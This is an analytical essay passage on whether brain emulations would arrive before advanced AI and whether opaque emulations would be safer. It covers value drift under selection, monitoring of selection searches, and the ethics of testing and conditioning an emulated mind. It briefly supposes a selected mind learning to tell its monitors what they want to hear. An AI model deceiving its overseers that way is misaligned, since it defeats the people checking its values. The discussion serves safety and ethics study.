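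Much more capable AI could probably produce the first human emulation before the late 2040s, but probably not until a year or more after such AI arrives. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and the work would probably take more than one batch. A careful team would emulate a mouse and check the emulation's behavior before scanning a person. Preparing a human brain for the microscope also takes weeks, no matter how many robots share the work.

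AI might improve a great deal in that time. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on Alexander's current blog, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to being obviously smarter than the greatest human experts in 90 percent of fields. It gives a 25 percent chance that this will take less than one year and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than four. AI could therefore already be doing better science than any person when the first emulated scientist starts running, and few employers would then pay for emulations.

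### Ability without insight

Engineers produced general abilities in AI by training networks that they still can't explain, so Hanson was wrong to assume that building AI would require roughly the same insight as understanding a brain.

This is close to what Hanson predicted for emulations. He was right that people could make a thinking machine without a theory of thought and that it would be opaque, but they did it without copying a brain. The idea of copying people still partly applies. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that a network trained on pictures and people's descriptions of them absorbs part of what human vision does. Similarly, a language model learns from the writing of millions of people without any brain scans.

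Hanson's informal poll could not detect a general method that would later overtake the specialized ones in many fields at once, because each researcher judged how far the methods of one field had come.

Premise 5 is defensible only as a conditional claim. If people built fast emulations without understanding how they learn, and AI could not yet do research, emulations might remain opaque for hundreds of subjective years. For that to happen now, something like an international ban on more capable systems would probably have to hold AI back for decades while brain research continued. Extra money for emulation might not be enough to make it arrive before AI. Salamon pointed out that the three things emulation needs (hardware, brain imaging and models of how neurons compute) also help people build brain-like AI.

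### AI as the neuroscientist

If AI does come first, it could also do much of the work of understanding brains. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years, and that paying people to check the computer's tracing of each neuron would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released an AI tool, PATHFINDER, that reduces this checking about 80-fold. Schons writes for Asimov Press that, with two new laboratory techniques as well, the map might take about five years and cost $100 million.

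Tracing neurons is easier to automate than explaining what they do. The Redwood Research estimate rests largely on AI's success with big programming tasks that require few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. Explaining a brain may require many new ideas, and checking results from living tissue is slow and expensive.

An emulation would make it much easier to check an AI's claim about what a circuit does. The AI could write a short program to do the same job, substitute it for the circuit in one copy of the emulation, and compare that copy with an unaltered one. Errors that appeared only after months of learning would be harder to find, but the AI could repeat the test for thousands of circuits without waiting for cells to grow.

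The AI's explanation might be too long or strange for any person to follow. Emulations would then still be opaque to people, but people could have the AI redesign them. For example, a law firm could have it merge two copies of the firm's lawyer.

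## Whether opaque emulations would be safer than ones that can be redesigned

Opacity would frustrate people who want cleverer workers, but some people who worry about dangerous AI would welcome it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes imagines a "binary blob" that perfectly simulates one very smart and nice adult. Its owners can run it, but if they change random bits, it mostly breaks. He thinks this would be a great situation for AI safety, because people could run many sped-up copies of someone they trusted, and the copies could take their time working out how to build more powerful AI that shares human aims.

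Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to get such a blob. His reasoning has six steps.

1. A faithful copy of a decent person begins with that person's motives.
2. If its owners can only run the copy, it keeps those motives.
3. Many such copies could therefore do a great deal of difficult work safely.
4. Nobody can build a faithful copy without understanding how the brain learns and what drives it.
5. Anyone with this understanding can also build larger minds with different drives.
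6. The understanding will leak, and some people will use it that way.

A secret project with good internal controls might run only emulations of trusted people. But Byrnes expects that once anyone published the results, others would try "all sorts of crazy experimentation". Someone might, for example, replace a mind's innate drives with a single drive to maximize a company's share price.

If Hanson is right that cell models and a scan are enough, step 4 is false, and the first emulations could be much like the blob. The fly models suggest a middle case, in which builders would have to know how circuits learn but wouldn't have to read a person's memories and skills. That would be bad for safety, because people who know the learning rules can grow a new and larger mind that wouldn't start with any decent person's character.

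Hanson's kind of opacity is not enough for step 2, because his emulations can still be tweaked. A tweak that worked like the Parkinson's drugs could give an opaque mind worse motives.

Even an unaltered copy might not be safe. People can be ambitious and cruel, and nobody knows how a decent person would behave after becoming a million fast copies. The first volunteers might also be unusually willing to take risks, since scanning destroys the brain. Scanning people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death would reduce this bias.

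### How selection could change values

Value drift becomes a greater danger if owners try to improve an opaque emulation by altering copies at random and keeping the best performers. They would be testing each copy's abilities without knowing how it stores its values. An alteration might help an emulated lawyer draft contracts faster by making her care less whether they are fair, and the owners would see only that her score had risen.

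Suppose each round shifts a mind's values by an amount v. If the shifts go in random directions, they partly cancel, and after n rounds the values have typically moved about v√n. If the test keeps favoring the same kind of shift, such as greater ruthlessness, they move vn. After 100 rounds, the values have moved about 10v with random shifts and 100v with consistent ones. Nobody can measure v in a real mind, but in a long enough search, even a slight bias in the test would do more damage than larger random changes.

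An emulation whose values had drifted would still have started with human values, unlike an AI built from scratch. It might keep enough of them to make the outcome much better than human extinction. But it could also keep a human capacity for malice, which might make the outcome worse than extinction.

One remedy is to leave a long time between rounds of the search, so that the winners can study how it is changing them and revise the method. This works only if the early winners still want to protect the original values and their understanding of minds improves faster than those values drift. Unmodified emulations could help by monitoring the search. Testing a mind on hard problems takes subjective time, so a search that seemed fast to ordinary people would seem slow to emulations running at the same speed as the minds being tested. They would have plenty of time to question each winner, though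 a clever winner might learn to tell them what they wanted to hear.

Owners could also stop early, once they had minds somewhat more intelligent than any human, and have those minds work on designing safe AI. This would work only if a few rounds added enough ability without much drift, and if someone recognized the right moment to stop.

Neither precaution helps if someone else runs the search faster or for longer, which is a reason to restrict the technology to a regulated few or a single owner. Restriction works only if those owners are careful and can prevent leaks, which both Hanson and Byrnes think would be hard. A single owner would also have an enormous workforce and no rival. Because random alterations would produce many psychologically broken copies, the people willing to run such a search on copies of themselves might be less cautious than most.

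### Adjusting motives on purpose

Owners might instead try to correct an emulation's motives directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers doing this with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. Like other tweaks, this wouldn't require knowing how a brain stores its values.

Drugs are imprecise safeguards. A simulated drug might make an emulated lawyer less ambitious, and so less likely to seek power, but no known drug gives someone a particular principle, such as never deceiving a client. A safeguard also has to work in situations that nobody has tested. Brains cope fairly well with injury and aging, which our ancestors faced, but they did not evolve to cope with an altered receptor in one small region. A dose that kept the lawyer gentle might stop working, or have a different effect, after selection had made her much more intelligent.

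Hanson gives values less weight. He has compared choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to move to. A migrant cares mainly whether the people there obey the law and make good trading partners, and much less about how they answer surveys about values. On this view, people could tolerate some value drift in emulations as long as both groups accepted the same law. The comparison is most reassuring while each group needs the other. Hanson allows that if robots became vastly more capable than people, humans would be like retirees who rely on others to respect their property. Emulations whose values had drifted far enough might not respect it.

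### Whether the copy would deserve trust

Skeptics doubt that anyone could be confident that an emulation was a faithful copy. An emulation with slightly wrong cell models might act like someone drunk or insane. Brown, a neuroscientist who discusses uploading for MIT's McGovern Institute, observes that scientists don't agree on what makes an emulation "good enough", and worries that people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them.

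Even a perfect copy of a human mind might be less trustworthy than an AI. Engineers can inspect a language model's internal activity, and by the time anyone builds an emulation, they will have put far more effort into training and testing AI for safety. A person's past conduct is also poor evidence of how she would behave as software running faster than everyone she knows.

Opacity doesn't clearly make emulations less safe than new AI systems. Engineers could record an emulation's activity as completely as a large language model's, and they still can't explain most of what such a model has learned. Colleagues might also have known the volunteer for thirty years before she was scanned, far longer than anyone has known a new AI. But a living person can offer the same judgment at far lower cost, and without any doubt about whether a copy is accurate, so emulations would be worth having mainly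 if the world needed more trusted work than living people could do.

Some people hope to make a trusted emulation gradually more intelligent until it is a superhuman mind with human values. Skeptics answer that if a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, a large gain in intelligence could alter it far more. They add that these changes might be harder to interpret than changes in an AI whose structure engineers chose. Others would study an emulation as a working example of human values, though researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from text.

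AI will probably arrive first, so emulations could reduce its dangers mainly if governments paused AI development for long enough to build them. The skeptics' rough figures suggest how little money spent now would help. They put the chance that emulations would be useful for safety at 10 percent and, if so, the chance of a suitable pause at another 10 percent. They suppose that having emulations before the pause collapsed would then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million now might bring emulations forward by about nine days, which would raise the chance of having them in time by roughly 0.3 percentage points. The total reduction in risk is

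0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. All of these inputs are guesses, and someone who thought a long pause likely would get an answer several times larger.

### Research that stops halfway

Some critics think emulation research would do harm even if a finished emulation were safe. Before a project could emulate a whole human mind, it would produce partial brain models, such as an accurate account of how a patch of cortex learns. Other people could make a model of mouse cortex many times larger and train it to be useful. The result might be powerful but lack human motives. These critics conclude that a project that solved between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be dangerous, and that most projects that made progress would end up in that range.

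Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology makes this worse. Training a model to be useful is much easier than making it work as a human mind does. A patched emulation might therefore seem human for half a minute and then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. A project could leave out the slower forms of learning, but then its emulation couldn't form new ideas and would be of little use for safety research.

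Hanson's method of copying a brain without understanding it wouldn't avoid the problem entirely, because the same tools would let someone copy part of a brain and experiment with it. But a partial copy would be harder to build on than a readable learning algorithm.

The most direct reply is that AI has advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience. The skeptics who doubt emulations would help with safety also estimate that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The critics can answer that a leak would matter more during a pause, when AI companies were no longer making rapid progress themselves and emulations would be most useful.

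Byrnes agrees that a project aiming for full emulation is probably harmful, but he strongly favors mapping the brain's connections. He thinks a wiring map would add little to what researchers already know about learning in the cortex, but could reveal much more about the older regions that produce innate drives, including whatever makes people compassionate. That might help engineers give AI good motives. It is uncertain whether research on the two could be kept separate in practice, because a project that needs a working person has to study both the cortex and the older regions. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* leaves open the question of whether people should work on emulation at all, and the organization knew of nobody studying it full time.

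### What people would owe an emulation

If emulations have interests of their own, the methods that make them safe for humans might be terrible for them. The philosophers Bradley and Saad explore this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) with a thought experiment about an emulation called Emma. Their argument requires only a non-negligible chance that she is conscious.

A company called OpenMind builds Emma around 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the volunteers' averages. At first her thinking is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. She becomes coherent only after about a million more years of trial and error.

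OpenMind then tests her motives. It often tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, and when it dislikes what she does, it erases her memory and adjusts her. It makes her feel stress or fear whenever she has certain thoughts, until she stops having them. For many office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. OpenMind allows limited use of her after about ten million subjective years of this, and copies of her go through roughly ten billion more before her full release.

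Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including destroying copies, brainwashing Emma and exploiting her labor. They conclude that people should delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems. They don't claim that a typical emulation would suffer all ten wrongs or that ethical treatment is impossible.

Opacity would make some of the wrongs more likely. OpenMind relies on trial and error, so it has to create many damaged minds to get one that works, whereas engineers who understood Emma might correct a fault directly. An owner who ran only faithful copies of a willing adult would avoid much of this harm, but somebody might have to make many failed copies before the first faithful one.

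OpenMind could back up damaged copies instead of deleting them, but it would then have to decide which versions to save and eventually what to do with them. It could watch for brain states that mean pain in humans, but Emma spends much of her development in states that no human has been in. Compensating copies for their suffering would not solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay raise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. In a search through altered copies, the compensation might not reach the copy that suffered, because the surviving copies are different individuals. The harm may also begin before anyone emulates a person. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports that Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation also covers animal brains, and Bradley and Saad cite him for the point that the research may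 require painful experiments on living animals.

Consent helps more in Hanson's scenario than in Emma's. Emma had no life before the company made her, so she couldn't agree to the process that shaped her. She couldn't agree to the tests either, because they work only if she doesn't know about them. The emulated lawyer was an adult before her scan. She could agree to make a copy that works for an hour and then ends, and the copy would start out remembering that she agreed and why. Her agreement counts for less if the employer then alters the copy, because the result may be someone who would have refused. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose mind changes so much that agreeing at one stage wouldn't show that she still agreed later.

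An employer could avoid refusals by making the lawyer want whatever the job requires. Some philosophers defend creating willing servants. Steve Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-matic, that makes artificial people to order, and argues that it would be permissible for its users to order people who want above all to serve them. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that takes great pleasure in diving into the sun to collect data. They think creating Sun Probe would be wrong if its mission were trivial, because the probe would then value its own life too little.

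Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers can't give her such desires from the start and have to impose them through long training. They also think a willing servant should be able to reflect on its values and change them. Both objections apply even more clearly to the lawyer, who had a marriage and plans of her own before her employer adjusted her. Paying her fairly would not be enough if her employer had also removed her interest in anything she could buy.
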